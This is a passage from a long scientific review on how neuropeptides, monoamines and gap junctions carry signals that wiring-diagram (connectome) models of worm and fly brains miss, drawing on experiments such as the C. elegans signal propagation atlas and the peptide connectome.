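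The simulated motor neurons could power the wings without gap junctions. A steady input of 12 spikes a second produced enough lift to carry the fly's weight. But in free flight, the simulated fly tipped more than 45 degrees within a quarter of a second, and it stayed up only with a control program that other researchers had trained. Muñoz Arias suggests that real flies may stabilize themselves partly through properties missing from the wiring diagram, such as gap junctions, or that the simulated body is too unlike a real fly's. Gap junctions among MN1 to MN5 would probably not solve this problem, because they smooth the wings' power and do not detect tipping.

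### Electrical synapses and feeling

Little evidence ties electrical synapses to affect in particular. In one of the closest cases, *Comparative connectomics reveals stage-specific gap junction rewiring that reshapes avoidance behavior* reports that worms in the dauer stage, a dormant form that larvae enter in harsh conditions, have stage-specific gap junctions in the circuit that responds to harmful stimuli. The researchers confirmed these junctions in a second set of images. People cite avoidance of harm as evidence of pain, but a change in avoidance may be only a change in a reflex. *Cellular composition and circuit organization of the locus coeruleus of adult mice* reports electrical coupling among neurons of the locus coeruleus, a brain region involved in arousal. That coupling might influence how a mouse feels, but the recordings did not test this.

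Much of the other evidence has no obvious connection with feeling. *Bilateral interactions of optic-flow sensitive neurons coordinate course control in flies* found that gap junctions, which are also involved in flight and escape, help flies turn in response to motion across both eyes. *Mutual coupling of neurons in the circadian master clock* found that reducing either of two innexins in the fly's clock neurons lengthens its daily rhythm of activity. Electrical synapses seem to be a general component of nervous systems, much like chemical ones. A simulation without them may get a fly's steering wrong as well as its fear, if flies have fear. Their absence is a good reason to doubt that a simulation works like the animal, but it gives little support to the more specific claim that connectome-only models leave out the mechanisms of feeling.

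## The worm's signals and its neuropeptide network

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* provides a stricter test of wiring than the fly does. Its map, unlike the fly's, includes gap junctions, which are electrical synapses. If signals in the worm travel where the map shows no route, electrical synapses missing from the map are therefore unlikely to be the reason. The worm also has only 302 neurons, 188 of them in its head, so an experimenter can activate them one at a time and watch how the others respond.

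### Activating one neuron at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, activated neurons one at a time in 113 worms and recorded how other neurons responded. Every neuron made two added proteins. One let the team activate the cell with light, and the other glowed more brightly when calcium rose inside the cell, as it does when a neuron is active. The team aimed a laser spot the size of a single neuron at one cell for up to half a second, recorded the other cells for 30 seconds, and then moved on to another cell. The worms were awake but held still.

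The recordings cover 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of the possible pairs in the head. For each pair, the team compared the second neuron's activity after the first was activated with recordings in which no neuron was activated. Pairs with a large and consistent response counted as functionally connected. Pairs that reliably lacked a response counted as functionally non-connected, and many pairs met neither standard. The test found 1,310 functionally connected pairs, about 6% of the total. By the test's standard, about 5% of these, or 65 pairs, may be false positives. Functionally connected neurons don't have to be wired directly to each other, and the shortest wired route between them had 2.1 steps on average.

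Randi and colleagues call their count a lower bound. Their test requires a response that recurs across trials and animals, and it excludes many neuron pairs whose recordings appear to show a clear response. Responses in the same pair often varied in size and timing, and sometimes in sign, presumably partly because the worm's internal state varied. A connection that works only in a hungry worm, for example, could easily fail the test. Inhibition is especially easy to miss because it shows only in neurons that are already active. They found that 11% of functional connections were inhibitory, while an earlier estimate for the worm's synapses was about 20%.

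The added proteins also slowed the worms. They crawled at 0.02 millimeters a second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, so their signals may not be entirely normal.

### How well the wiring predicts the signals

A synapse count describes only the direct connection between two neurons, but a signal can take many routes at once. The team therefore compared its recordings with a simulation of the whole network. The simulation used synapse counts for connection strengths, gene expression for their signs, and common assumptions about equations and timing.

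The wiring had some predictive value. Directly connected neurons were more likely to be functionally connected than neurons several steps apart, and pairs with a large predicted response tended to have a larger measured one. Gene expression also helped predict whether some connections were excitatory or inhibitory. The neuron SAAD releases acetylcholine, but its partner OLL makes a receptor through which acetylcholine inhibits. Earlier researchers had predicted from gene expression that SAAD inhibits OLL, and the recordings matched that prediction. The Shiu model's rule would have made this connection excitatory.

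Across all pairs, however, the simulation predicted the size of the response very poorly. The team scored it with a standard measure:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (\text{measured} - \text{predicted})^2}{\sum (\text{measured} - \text{average})^2}$$

A perfect score is 1, and a modeler who predicts the same average response for every pair scores 0. The simulation scored below 0.

Bad guesses about strength and sign could explain this result without any missing signals, so the team had a computer find the strengths and signs that best fitted the recordings, using only connections in the wiring diagram. The fit improved but was still poor. Randi and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation's equations might also be wrong. But a large fraction of neuron pairs with a direct wired connection were functionally non-connected, and that finding doesn't depend on a simulation.

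Knowing a synapse's transmitter and receptor may not reveal whether one neuron excites or inhibits another. The temperature-sensing neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also sends a peptide signal.

The team also tried to predict which neurons tend to be active together in worms that nobody was stimulating. Synapse counts did this badly, and the simulation did somewhat better. The best predictions came from the measured responses themselves. For each pair, the team had calculated a function $k_{ij}$ that turns the activity of neuron $j$ into the response of neuron $i$:

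$$\Delta F_i(t) = \int_0^{\infty} k_{ij}(s)\,\Delta F_j(t-s)\,ds$$

Here $\Delta F$ is the change in a cell's glow, and $k_{ij}(s)$ is how strongly activity $s$ seconds ago still affects neuron $i$ now. The function $k_{ij}$ combines all the routes a signal takes, whether or not they appear in the wiring diagram.

### Signals outside the synapses

Neuropeptides are short, active pieces that enzymes cut from longer proteins. Neurons pack them into dense-core vesicles, small sacs that look dark under an electron microscope. When a vesicle merges with the cell's outer membrane, often away from any synapse, it releases peptides that spread to cells with matching receptors. Most of these receptors, which contain no ion channel, activate G proteins inside the cell. The G proteins start a chain of reactions that can raise calcium or change how easily the cell fires. According to *Caenorhabditis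 elegans in neuroscience* (2026), neurons release several peptides along with their fast transmitters.

Worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31* cannot release dense-core vesicles properly. Randi and colleagues repeated their experiment in 18 of these mutants. Many functional connections survived, as the team had expected for signals that cross ordinary synapses, but a smaller share of pairs was functionally connected than in normal worms. The recordings also matched the wiring-based simulation better, though still poorly. Because the mutation removes signals that the map lacks, this improvement is good evidence that those signals had caused some of the mismatch. The remaining mismatch must have other causes, probably including wrong connection strengths and equations in the simulation.

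The neuron RID shows the effect clearly. It has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that activating it would have no effect on three types of sensory neuron, URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in normal worms, and their responses were weaker or absent in the mutants. All three make receptors for peptides that RID produces. The shortest wired routes from RID to these neurons take two or three steps and depend on single synapses that appear in only one of four mapped worms.

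The team then searched all its data for pairs that were functionally connected in normal worms and functionally non-connected in the mutants. It found 53 candidates for communication entirely outside the wiring. This figure counts only the pairs that passed both strict tests, although The Transmitter's *Plugging invisible gaps in the synaptic connectome* describes it as the number of connections the mutants lost. The real number is probably higher, because the search excludes a pair if a wired route carries part of the same signal.

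Monoamines also travel in dense-core vesicles, so the mutation doesn't isolate peptides, but most of the 53 pairs have a matching peptide and receptor. In one pair, M3L has no synapse or gap junction with URYVL but makes two peptides for which URYVL has receptors. These signals were about as fast as the other functional connections, and some vesicle-dependent signals took less than a second. Biologists had mostly thought that peptides adjust circuits slowly, but in the worm some apparently also act as fast transmitters.

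### Building a map of possible peptide signals

The mutants show that signals outside the wiring matter, but they don't show which neurons exchange which peptides. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) combines three kinds of data to map which neurons could exchange which peptides.

The first is gene expression. An earlier project had measured the RNA in each type of worm neuron, showing which peptide and receptor genes each type uses. Such measurements contain false positives, so the team checked the data for 17 peptide genes and nine receptor genes against worms whose cells glow if they use a particular gene. The strictest cutoff for the RNA data matched the glowing cells best.

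The second is a list of which peptides activate which receptors. Beets, Zels and colleagues (2023), in *System-wide mapping of peptide-GPCR interactions in C. elegans*, tested more than 55,000 possible combinations and found 461 that worked. Some needed much more peptide than others. The usual measure is the EC50, the concentration that produces half the maximum response. In the simplest case, a concentration $c$ produces the fraction

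$$\frac{c}{c + \text{EC}_{50}}$$

of the maximum. At 100 nanomolar, a peptide with an EC50 of 5 produces 95% of its maximum effect, while one with an EC50 of 500 produces 17%. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues kept combinations with an EC50 of up to 500 nanomolar, because experiments in living worms had confirmed some in that range. This left 92 couples, each made up of one peptide gene and one receptor gene.

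The third ingredient is an assumption about how far a peptide can travel. The team considered four ranges: neurons touching the releasing cell, neurons in the same bundle of fibers, neurons in the same region of the body (head, midbody or tail), and the whole worm. It tested the shortest range with 23 receptors that have only one known peptide each. If peptides reach only touching neurons, every cell with one of these receptors should touch a cell that makes its peptide. For 21 of the 23 receptors, at least one cell did not. The receptor NMUR-1, for example, occurs in all four layers of the nerve ring, the worm's main bundle of fibers in the head, but the neurons that make its peptide run through only one layer.

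Some peptides probably travel between bundles too. The pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, has its own small nervous system. Seven of 13 receptors in its neurons match a peptide that only neurons outside the pharynx make, which suggests that these peptides get in from outside. This inference assumes that cells make receptors only where the known peptide can reach them, but some of the receptors may respond to an unidentified signal from nearby. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues used the two middle assumptions for most of their analysis. *A gene expression atlas of a juvenile nervous system* (2025), which maps the peptide network of young larvae, also uses the body-region rule and puts the distance at about 50 micrometers.

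With these three ingredients, the map is easy to calculate. Let $P_n(j)$ be 1 if neuron $j$ makes the peptide in couple $n$, and 0 if it doesn't. Let $R_n(i)$ be 1 if neuron $i$ makes the receptor, and let $D_{ij}$ be 1 if the peptide can travel from $j$ to $i$ under the chosen assumption. Then

$$W_{ij} = D_{ij} \sum_{n=1}^{92} P_n(j)\, R_n(i)$$

is the number of ways in which neuron $j$ could signal to neuron $i$ with a peptide. If $j$ makes three of the peptides and $i$ has receptors for two of them, $W_{ij} = 2$ when the cells are close enough and 0 when they are not.

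### A much denser network than the synapses

Each of the 92 couples forms a separate network. In most, only a limited set of neurons makes the peptide and only a limited set has the receptor. In 23, a few neurons signal to many, and in eight, many signal to a few. Under the same-bundle assumption, the 92 networks have 31,479 connections in total, the figure given in UKRI's *First wireless map of worm's nervous system revealed*. The worm has only about 2,300 connections by chemical synapse. The table compares the networks. Its last column gives the number of neurons in each network's core, a group of hubs with more connections to one another than their total numbers of connections would predict.

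| Network | Share of possible connections | Neurons in the core |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical synapses | 2.5% | 11 |
| Monoamines | 2.4% | Fewer than 20 |
| Peptides, within a bundle | 34% | 156 |
| Peptides, within a body region | 44% | 166 |

The core of the peptide network contains more than half of the worm's neurons. William Schafer, one of the project's leaders, told The Transmitter that the network at first looked like "a big hairball". The team then grouped neurons by the peptide signals they receive and found three clusters, with 155 neurons in total. One is mostly motor neurons, one is a mixture with many sensory neurons, and the third contains the main hubs. The motor and sensory clusters have few direct peptide links with each other, but both are linked to the hubs.

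Many hubs of the synaptic network are also hubs of the neuropeptide network. All 11 neurons in the synaptic core are among the 25 with the most peptide connections under the same-bundle assumption. The two AVK neurons, the two PVQ neurons, PVT and PVR have even more, though their synaptic connections are unremarkable. AVK and PVT make no known fast transmitter or monoamine, and the fibers of PVQ contain unusually many dense-core vesicles. A modeler who ranked neurons by their synapses would have little reason to pick out any of these six.

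About 1,500 pairs of neurons have both a chemical synapse and a possible peptide link. They account for about two-thirds of the synaptic connections but only 5% of the peptide links, so most peptide links run between neurons with no chemical synapse between them. Some pairs could signal through many different peptide-receptor combinations. The AVD neurons, which are involved in backward movement, and PQR, which senses oxygen, have the most, with 18.

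Peptides also reach parts of the nervous system that the wiring almost isolates. Every type of neuron in the pharynx receives at least 90% of its peptide links from outside the pharynx. The two CAN neurons, which run along the worm's excretory canal, have no chemical synapses but may exchange peptide signals with much of the nervous system. The CAN cells and M4, a neuron in the pharynx, are the only neurons whose removal kills the worm, yet deleting the CAN cells from a connectome-only model would have almost no effect.

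*Thermodynamic connectivity reveals functional specialization and multiplex organization of extrasynaptic signaling* (Sunil, Benali and Moutuou, 2026) compares the peptide links with every route through the wiring. It uses the version of the peptide map with no distance limit, which has 54,035 links, or 59% of those possible. To measure how well the wiring connects two neurons, it adds up all the paths between them, giving a path of $n$ steps the weight $e^{-5.103n}$. Each extra step divides a path's weight by about 165, although there are many more long paths than short ones.

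By this measure, 6,759 of the peptide links join neurons with no wired route between them, and the CAN cells, M1, I1 and M4 have the most such links. Sunil and colleagues conclude that the neurons most important for survival rely mainly on diffusing signals. This is plausible but not certain, because neurons with little wiring would rank highest whatever their function, and the analysis doesn't show that the worm dies without their peptides. The measure also sets no limit on distance, so it may include links that don't exist.

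### From a tap on the dish to an aroused worm

One of the best-understood peptide signals starts when an experimenter taps the worm's dish. The worm backs away, then crawls forward faster than usual for up to two minutes, during which it also reacts more strongly to harmful chemicals. In *An Afferent Neuropeptide System Transmits Mechanosensory Signals Triggering Sensitization and Arousal* (2018), Chew, Tanizawa and colleagues traced the signal behind this second response.

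The tap activates the touch neurons, which release a peptide called FLP-20. Worms without the FLP-20 gene backed away from a gentle touch as well as normal worms did, but after a tap they sped up less and their response to harmful chemicals didn't become clearly stronger. When the team restored the gene only in the touch neurons, both effects of the tap returned.

To find the receptor, Chew and colleagues put 79 candidates into cultured mammalian cells, one at a time, along with a protein used to detect rises in calcium. Only one, FRPR-3, responded strongly to FLP-20. Worms without this receptor had the same defects as worms without the peptide, and removing both genes made the defects no worse, as expected if the two belong to the same pathway.

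Several neurons make the receptor FRPR-3, but RID seems to be the important one. This is the cell whose signals Randi and colleagues could not predict from the wiring. Touching the worm produced a calcium signal in RID in 79% of trials with normal worms, 38% with worms without the receptor and 11% with worms without the peptide, so the peptide may have a second receptor. Activating RID with light was enough to strengthen the worm's escape response to a later stimulus.

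RID in turn affects ASH, the main sensory neuron for harmful stimuli. After a touch, ASH responded more strongly to glycerol, which worms avoid. No synapse or gap junction connects RID to ASH. When the team reduced *unc-31* in RID, so that it released fewer vesicles, the tap no longer sensitized the worm normally. The step from RID to ASH is the least certain, because the team did not identify the peptide that carries the signal. Reducing an enzyme that many worm peptides need had no significant effect on this step, so the signal may be a peptide that doesn't need the enzyme. RID also has a few synapses and gap junctions with other cells, which may contribute to the faster crawling.

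A good simulation of the worm's wiring might back away from a tap, because the touch neurons have wired connections to the cells that drive backward movement. It would lack the neuropeptide FLP-20, so it probably wouldn't stay aroused or become more sensitive to harm. These missing responses are better evidence of affect than a reflex is, because they are lasting changes in how the animal reacts to danger. They are still weak evidence, because a worm could become more sensitive for two minutes without feeling anything.

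### Possible signals and actual ones

The worm's peptide map shows which signals could exist, given what each cell makes. Under the two main assumptions, a third or more of all neuron pairs have a possible peptide link. Randi and colleagues mapped the signals they could detect, and only 6% of the pairs they measured were functionally connected by any route. Many of the possible links may be real but too slow or too weak to pass their strict test, and others may not operate at all.

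A cell that uses a peptide gene may not release the peptide. The expression data measure RNA, and the cell still has to make a long protein from it, cut the protein and pack the pieces into vesicles. *Neuropeptides encoded by nlp-49 modulate locomotion, arousal and egg-laying behaviours* (2018) reports that chemists had detected at least 200 of the more than 300 peptides predicted from the worm's genes. The map also simplifies release. According to *Hierarchical regulation of functionally antagonistic neuropeptides expressed in a single neuron pair* (2024), biologists disagree about whether different peptides in one cell share vesicles and whether exciting the cell releases all of them. If exciting a neuron doesn't always release all its peptides, the neuron could send different signals at different times, even to cells with receptors for all of them.

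The binding data have a similar weakness. Most work on matching receptors to their partners uses cells from other organisms, as *Dissecting the genetic landscape of GPCR signaling through phenotypic profiling* (2023) points out. A receptor that responds to a peptide in cultured cells may never be exposed to enough of it in a worm. Chew and colleagues confirmed their match with mutants and rescue experiments, but such work is slow, and nobody has done it for all 92 couples. A negative result can also mislead, because many peptides have overlapping roles and removing one may have no visible effect even if it normally carries a signal.

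The least certain part of the map is how far a peptide travels, which the team inferred from the receptors' locations rather than measured. The share of possible connections in the map rises from 34% to 59% as the assumed distance limit loosens. The limit has less effect on which neurons are hubs, since the same six rank highest under both main assumptions and remain important without any limit. Sensors that light up when a peptide arrives could eventually show how far peptides travel.

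The peptide network's density also weakens one argument that peptides explain how the 53 pairs communicate, seemingly outside the wiring. Most of these pairs have a matching peptide and receptor, but so would a third or more of pairs chosen at random. The match is evidence only to the extent that it is more common than chance. The change in the mutants is much better evidence.

Other errors make the map too sparse. The worm has about 150 genes for known or likely peptide receptors, but only 51 of these receptors have a partner in the map. The strict cutoff for gene expression leaves out some cells, and the map omits signals to and from cells that are not neurons.

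Even a perfect map of the neuropeptide network would have the same gaps as the matrix of synapses, since $W_{ij}$ doesn't give the strength, sign or duration of an effect.

### Tests of a hub neuron

Since the map appeared, biologists have tested some of its hubs, mainly AVK. *Antagonism between neuropeptides and monoamines in a distributed circuit for pathogen avoidance* (2024) studied how worms learn to leave a patch of harmful bacteria. In 25 strains of worm, the researchers removed an enzyme that neurons need to make peptides, targeting a different set of neurons in each strain. Two strains had significant trouble avoiding the bacteria, and both had lost the enzyme in AVK. Removing it from AVK alone caused the same defect as removing it from the whole animal. The peptide responsible seems to be FLP-1.

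AVK also helps control when a worm lays eggs, which it normally does where there is food. In *Food sensing controls C. elegans reproductive behavior by neuromodulatory disinhibition* (2025), blocking the release of vesicles from AVK disrupted the effect of food on egg laying. Increasing release suppressed egg laying even when food was present. *Functional analysis of conserved C. elegans bHLH family members uncovers lifespan control* (2025) found that AVK also influences how long the worm lives. The researchers hypothesize that AVK combines information about several internal states.

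These results fit the prediction that AVK has wide influence. But they are a fairly easy test of the map, because AVK was already the best known of the peptide hubs, with a role in sleep and arousal. A harder test would be to find an important function for a hub that nobody had studied. PVR would be a good choice, but *An entropic measure of diverse specialization highlights multifunctional neurons in annotated connectomes* (2026) still describes its function as poorly understood.

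*Divergence in neuronal signaling pathways despite conserved neuronal identity among Caenorhabditis species* (2025) also applied the mapping method to other worms. It compared three related species and found that their signaling pathways differ even though their neuron types are the same. A modeler should therefore be careful about using one species' peptide map to complete another's wiring diagram.

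### What is known about peptides in the fly

No one has made a comparable map for the fly. Biologists can match gene expression to every named neuron in the worm, but in most animals they cannot yet match it precisely to the individual cells in a connectome. Studies of the fly have instead mapped particular peptides or groups of cells. *Cell type-specific driver lines targeting the Drosophila central complex* surveyed 41 neuropeptides and 18 receptors in the adult fly's central brain. In *Neuropeptide F-expressing neurons in Drosophila constitute centrifugal pathway to optic lobes*, Wang and Lehmann (2026) found about 50 neurons that make neuropeptide F, which affects feeding, sleep, learning and the response to stress. These neurons form five clusters that send fibers to different parts of the brain.

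Hormone-releasing cells show most clearly what a fly connectome includes and what it lacks. McKim, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Synaptic connectome of a neurosecretory network in the Drosophila brain*, found 80 of them in the FlyWire map. Their fibers leave the brain through a pair of nerves and release peptides into the blood or directly onto organs such as the gut. The connectome shows much about their inputs, including that neurons from the gut influence them more strongly than any of the senses do and that most signals from taste neurons arrive indirectly.

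The hormone cells make few synapses onto other neurons, and one type, which releases a peptide called corazonin, makes most of these. In a connectome-only model, most of the hormone cells would therefore receive many signals and pass on almost none, even though in a living fly they release insulin-like peptides and other hormones that affect feeding, growth and reproduction.

The images contain some clues about the chemistry. McKim and colleagues needed to know which of two groups of six cells made which of two peptides. In two of the connectomes they examined, the vesicles in one group were about the same shade of gray as those in a neuron known to make the peptide myosuppressin, while the vesicles in the other group looked different. But nobody knows what 24 of the 80 cells in FlyWire release. McKim and colleagues also used gene expression to work out which hormone cells might signal to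 one another. Like the links in the worm's map, these are only possible links.

### Diffusion in a larger brain

Randi and colleagues suggest that diffusing peptides may suit the worm unusually well because it is so small. The time a molecule needs to spread grows with the square of the distance. The imaged tissue of the male fly's brain and nerve cord has the volume of a cube about 0.43 millimeters on a side, nearly nine times the 50 micrometers that one version of the worm's map allows a peptide to travel. A peptide would take about 75 times as long to spread that far, and the same amount would be hundreds of times more dilute. Some signals in the worm's head seem to cross much of the nervous system within a second. Diffusion is unlikely to carry signals that widely and quickly in a fly, and even less likely to in a mouse.

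But larger brains have other ways to distribute peptides. A neuron with long, branching fibers can release the same peptide in many places, so it only has to diffuse a short way from each. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues think some of the worm's hubs may work this way, since AVK, PVQ and PVR have unusually long fibers. Hormones can also travel in the blood, as the fly's do. Mammalian neurons make many peptides and receptors too, and defects in signaling by one peptide, orexin, can cause narcolepsy in people. A large brain probably depends less on peptides for fast signals between distant cells, but it may depend on them just as much for states such as sleep and hunger.

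A connectome shows where a neuron's fibers go, so it could reveal more about where a peptide acts in a large brain than in a worm. A modeler who knew which peptide each neuron makes could mark the likely release sites on the fly's existing connectome. The modeler would still need to know which cells have the receptors, since a cell can make them without having a synapse near the peptide's source.

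## Serotonin in the worm and dopamine in the fly

Where a neuron's fibers run is a good guide to where dopamine acts in the fly's learning center, but a poor guide to where serotonin acts in the worm. Both chemicals are monoamines, and both affect how an animal responds to things that are good or bad for it. In people, dopamine has a role in mood and in learning from rewards. If feeling depends partly on a chemical signal of value, these two systems are sensible places to look for that signal.

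### Eighteen neurons that reach most of the others

Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016), in *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, mapped the worm's monoamine signals from gene expression, as Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues later did for its peptides. Bentley's team counted a neuron as a sender if it makes a monoamine, judged mainly from its enzymes and transporters, and as a receiver if it makes a matching receptor. They linked every sender to every receiver of the same monoamine, regardless of distance, because experiments had shown that dopamine and serotonin from cells in the head can affect motor neurons in the tail.

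| Monoamine | Neurons that release it | Neurons with a receptor | Links | Links with no synapse or gap junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | 8 | 147 | 1,168 | 97% |
| Serotonin | 6 | 82 | 490 | 93% |
| Tyramine | 2 | 114 | 228 | 95% |
| Octopamine | 2 | 28 | 54 | 100% |
| All four | 18 | 235 | 1,940 | 96% |

Each network is shaped like a star, with a few senders in the middle and many receivers around them. The senders are mostly sensory and motor neurons, while the hubs of the synaptic network are interneurons. Only 80 of the 1,940 links coincide with a synapse or gap junction. The two RIM neurons, which release tyramine, make synapses onto 20 other neurons. Only seven of those 20 are among the 114 neurons that have a tyramine receptor.

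The other 13 partners receive synapses from RIM, a tyramine neuron, but have no known tyramine receptor. RIM probably uses a second, fast transmitter at those synapses. That explanation doesn't work for the worm's dopamine and octopamine neurons, which have no known fast transmitter. Bentley and colleagues suggest that their synapses may use peptides or receptors nobody has detected, or may not work at all. A connectome-only model would treat them as ordinary synapses.

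Biologists have since found some of the missing receptors. Muralidhara and Hardege (2025), in *The dopaminergic system of Caenorhabditis elegans*, list four ion channels that open when dopamine binds to them, one of which is in the 2016 map. The channels respond to concentrations of roughly 0.5 to 16 micromolar, while the most sensitive of the slower dopamine receptors responds to just 0.01. The worm may therefore use dopamine both at synapses, where it is concentrated, and far from them. All four channels inhibit the cell, so treating dopamine as excitatory, as the whole-brain fly models do, would give these connections the wrong sign.

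Like the peptide map, the monoamine map shows possible signals but not their strength or, in most cases, their sign. It probably omits some receivers, and finding more would probably make the overlap with the wiring even smaller. Its list of senders may also change, since *A neurotransmitter atlas of C. elegans males and hermaphrodites* identifies more cells that take up monoamines.

### Staying in one place for minutes

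A worm on a lawn of bacteria alternates between two states, roaming and dwelling. When it roams, it crawls quickly and rarely turns. When it dwells, it moves slowly, turns often and stays in a small area. Worms roam more when food is scarce or poor, but they also switch when nothing around them has changed.

In *Serotonin and the Neuropeptide PDF Initiate and Extend Opposing Behavioral States* (2013), Flavell, Pokala and colleagues tested 57 strains of worm, each missing a different receptor or gap junction component. They left single worms on a bacterial lawn for 16 hours and counted how many squares of a grid each had entered. Worms without MOD-1, a channel through which serotonin inhibits neurons, explored more than normal worms. Worms without the receptor for a neuropeptide called PDF explored much less.

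Worms that couldn't make serotonin also explored more. An earlier study had found the opposite, probably because its strain carried a second mutation. *Neuroendocrine gene expression coupling of interoceptive bacterial food cues to foraging behavior* used a different mutation in the same gene and again found more roaming.

The team then filmed worms for 90 minutes and used a statistical model to divide their movements into the two states. In normal worms, the chance that a bout of dwelling lasts longer than $t$ seconds is about

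$$P(T > t) = e^{-t/482}$$

About 29% of bouts therefore last more than ten minutes. The formula also implies a dwelling worm has about a 12% chance of leaving in any minute, however long it has already stayed.

Without MOD-1, 69% of dwelling bouts belonged to a group that averaged only about a minute, and roaming lasted longer than normal. Without PDF signaling, dwelling lasted longer and roaming was brief. Worms that lacked both receptors still switched between the two states, but neither lasted long. The worm's other circuits can apparently produce roaming and dwelling but need serotonin and PDF to sustain them.

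It would be hard to produce such long states with fast synapses alone. A self-exciting neuron with a time constant of 20 milliseconds could hold its activity for 482 seconds only if the strength of its loop, $w$, were 0.99996. At 0.999 the activity would fade with a time constant of only 20 seconds. A larger network with two stable patterns of activity might do better, since only a chance disturbance would switch it from one to the other. But the mutants suggest that the worm doesn't rely on wiring to sustain these states.

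Flavell and colleagues also used light to activate the serotonin neurons for a minute, and 70% of roaming worms began to dwell, compared with 19% of controls. The worms kept dwelling for about as long as they naturally would, even though the team had switched the neurons off again. Silencing the MOD-1 neurons for two minutes made existing bouts of dwelling last eight minutes longer than usual.

PDF works through cyclic AMP, a molecule that carries signals inside a cell. The team gave neurons with the PDF receptor an enzyme that makes cyclic AMP when exposed to light. A minute of light made 77% of dwelling worms roam, compared with 11% of controls.

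The serotonin that matters for exploration comes from two pairs of neurons, NSM in the pharynx and HSN in the middle of the body, and it inhibits at least three types of neuron. PDF comes mainly from other neurons, including AVB. Many of these cells also have synapses and gap junctions with one another, but not along the routes that serotonin and PDF take. AVB's synapses help the worm crawl forward from moment to moment, and its PDF helps keep the worm roaming for minutes. A connectome-only model would include AVB's synapses but leave out its PDF.

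The loss would also affect which neurons are active together. According to *A neural circuit for flexible control of persistent behavioral states*, NSM is active in long bouts during dwelling and inactive during roaming, when AVB is more active. Without PDF signaling, the two are sometimes active at the same time, which the normal circuit largely prevents.

Flavell and colleagues think roaming and dwelling may share mechanisms with emotional states because both, like moods, last a long time and can outlast their cause. That persistence makes them a useful model of how a nervous system could sustain something like a mood, but it is weak evidence that a dwelling worm is content.

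### Six receptors for serotonin

Dag, Nwabudike and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting the Functional Organization of the C. elegans Serotonergic System*, found that serotonin's effects are too complicated to simulate with one simple rule such as "slow down". The worm has six known serotonin receptors, each of which can be present or absent, so there are $2^6 = 64$ possible combinations. They tested all 64 by using light to activate NSM in worms away from food.

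Normal worms slowed down, as they do when they reach food. Worms that lacked any one receptor slowed less, and worms that lacked all six did not slow. MOD-1, SER-4 and LGC-50 could each slow the worm without the other five receptors. SER-1, SER-5 and SER-7 had little effect alone, but they changed how much the worm slowed when at least one of those three was present.

The effects of the receptors don't simply add up. A formula that gave each receptor a fixed effect and summed the effects explained 72% of the variation among strains. Adding 18 terms for particular combinations of receptors raised this to 90%. The longer formula could also predict the behavior of strains that the team had left out when fitting it, which suggests that the improvement didn't come only from having more terms.

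Hunger changed the effects too. In some strains, removing SER-5 made well-fed worms slow more and hungry worms slow less.

The location of a receptor seems to matter more than its type. Worms with only MOD-1 stayed slow as long as NSM was active, while worms with only SER-4 slowed briefly when NSM's activity rose suddenly. When the team put MOD-1 in the cells that normally have SER-4, the worms slowed only briefly, and when it put SER-4 in the cells that normally have MOD-1, the slowing lasted. Both receptors inhibit neurons, so the fly modelers' assumption that serotonin excites them would be wrong for both.

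In a separate experiment, without the receptor mutants, Dag and colleagues recorded neurons across the brain in seven worms as they found food. About 45% of the recorded neurons correlated with either NSM's activity or its rate of change. This doesn't show that NSM caused their activity, because many of these neurons help control crawling and would probably change in a worm that slowed down for some other reason.

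Neurons that followed NSM were more likely than others to have a serotonin receptor. They were also more likely to receive many of their synapses from neurons that have one. This supports using wiring diagrams, because it suggests that a modeler who added the receptors could use the synapses to predict where serotonin's effects spread next.

The source of the serotonin may also matter. According to *Deciphering the regulatory mechanism of neural behavioral decisions*, serotonin from NSM promotes dwelling, but serotonin from a pair of sensory neurons called ADF promotes roaming. Flavell and colleagues had found that removing serotonin from ADF made no difference to exploration, so ADF's role is uncertain.

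### Compartments in the mushroom body

Dopamine in the fly's mushroom body is arranged much more neatly. Odor receptor neurons send signals to 51 relay points, and projection neurons carry them on to about 2,000 Kenyon cells on each side of the brain. Each odor activates so few Kenyon cells that different odors activate mostly different ones. The Kenyon cells' signals then converge on only 34 output neurons, according to *Selective suppression and recall of long-term memories in Drosophila*, and these make the fly more likely to approach or avoid the odor.

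The axons of the Kenyon cells run side by side through 15 compartments, where they form synapses with the output neurons. *The neuronal architecture of the mushroom body* describes 20 types of dopamine neuron, each of which sends its axon to only one or two compartments. In *A connectome of a learning and memory center*, Takemura, Aso and colleagues (2017) reconstructed all 983 neurons in three of the compartments and found that each Kenyon cell synapses onto output neurons in all three. Dopamine can therefore change an odor's effect in one compartment without changing its effect in the next.

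This dopamine acts within only about two micrometers, so a dopamine neuron needs a branch in the compartment it affects, and the connectome shows that branch. Flavell and colleagues estimate that serotonin and PDF in the worm would have to diffuse 100 to 200 micrometers to reach their targets. The difference depends on the signal as well as the animal. SIFamide in the fly, for example, has widespread receptors and is more like serotonin in the worm.

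Experiments were still needed to find out what the dopamine does. *Mushroom body output neurons encode valence and guide memory-based action selection* reports that activating the output neuron of one compartment, γ1pedc, attracts flies. Yet if dopamine arrives there together with an odor, the fly learns to avoid that odor. The simplest explanation is that dopamine weakens the synapses through which the odor activates this output neuron. *Visualization of learning-induced synaptic plasticity in output neurons* supports this explanation with recordings in which the neuron's input fell after a single pairing of odor and punishment.

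### One odor and one shock

Suppose that odor A activates 100 Kenyon cells. Each has a synapse of strength 1 onto an output neuron that promotes approach and another of strength 1 onto an output neuron that promotes avoidance. Both output neurons receive 100 units of input, so the fly has no preference. An electric shock then arrives with the odor and activates a dopamine neuron that serves only the approach neuron's compartment. A simple learning rule for the synapse from Kenyon cell $i$ to the approach neuron is

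$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\,(1 - \eta\, k_i\, d)$$

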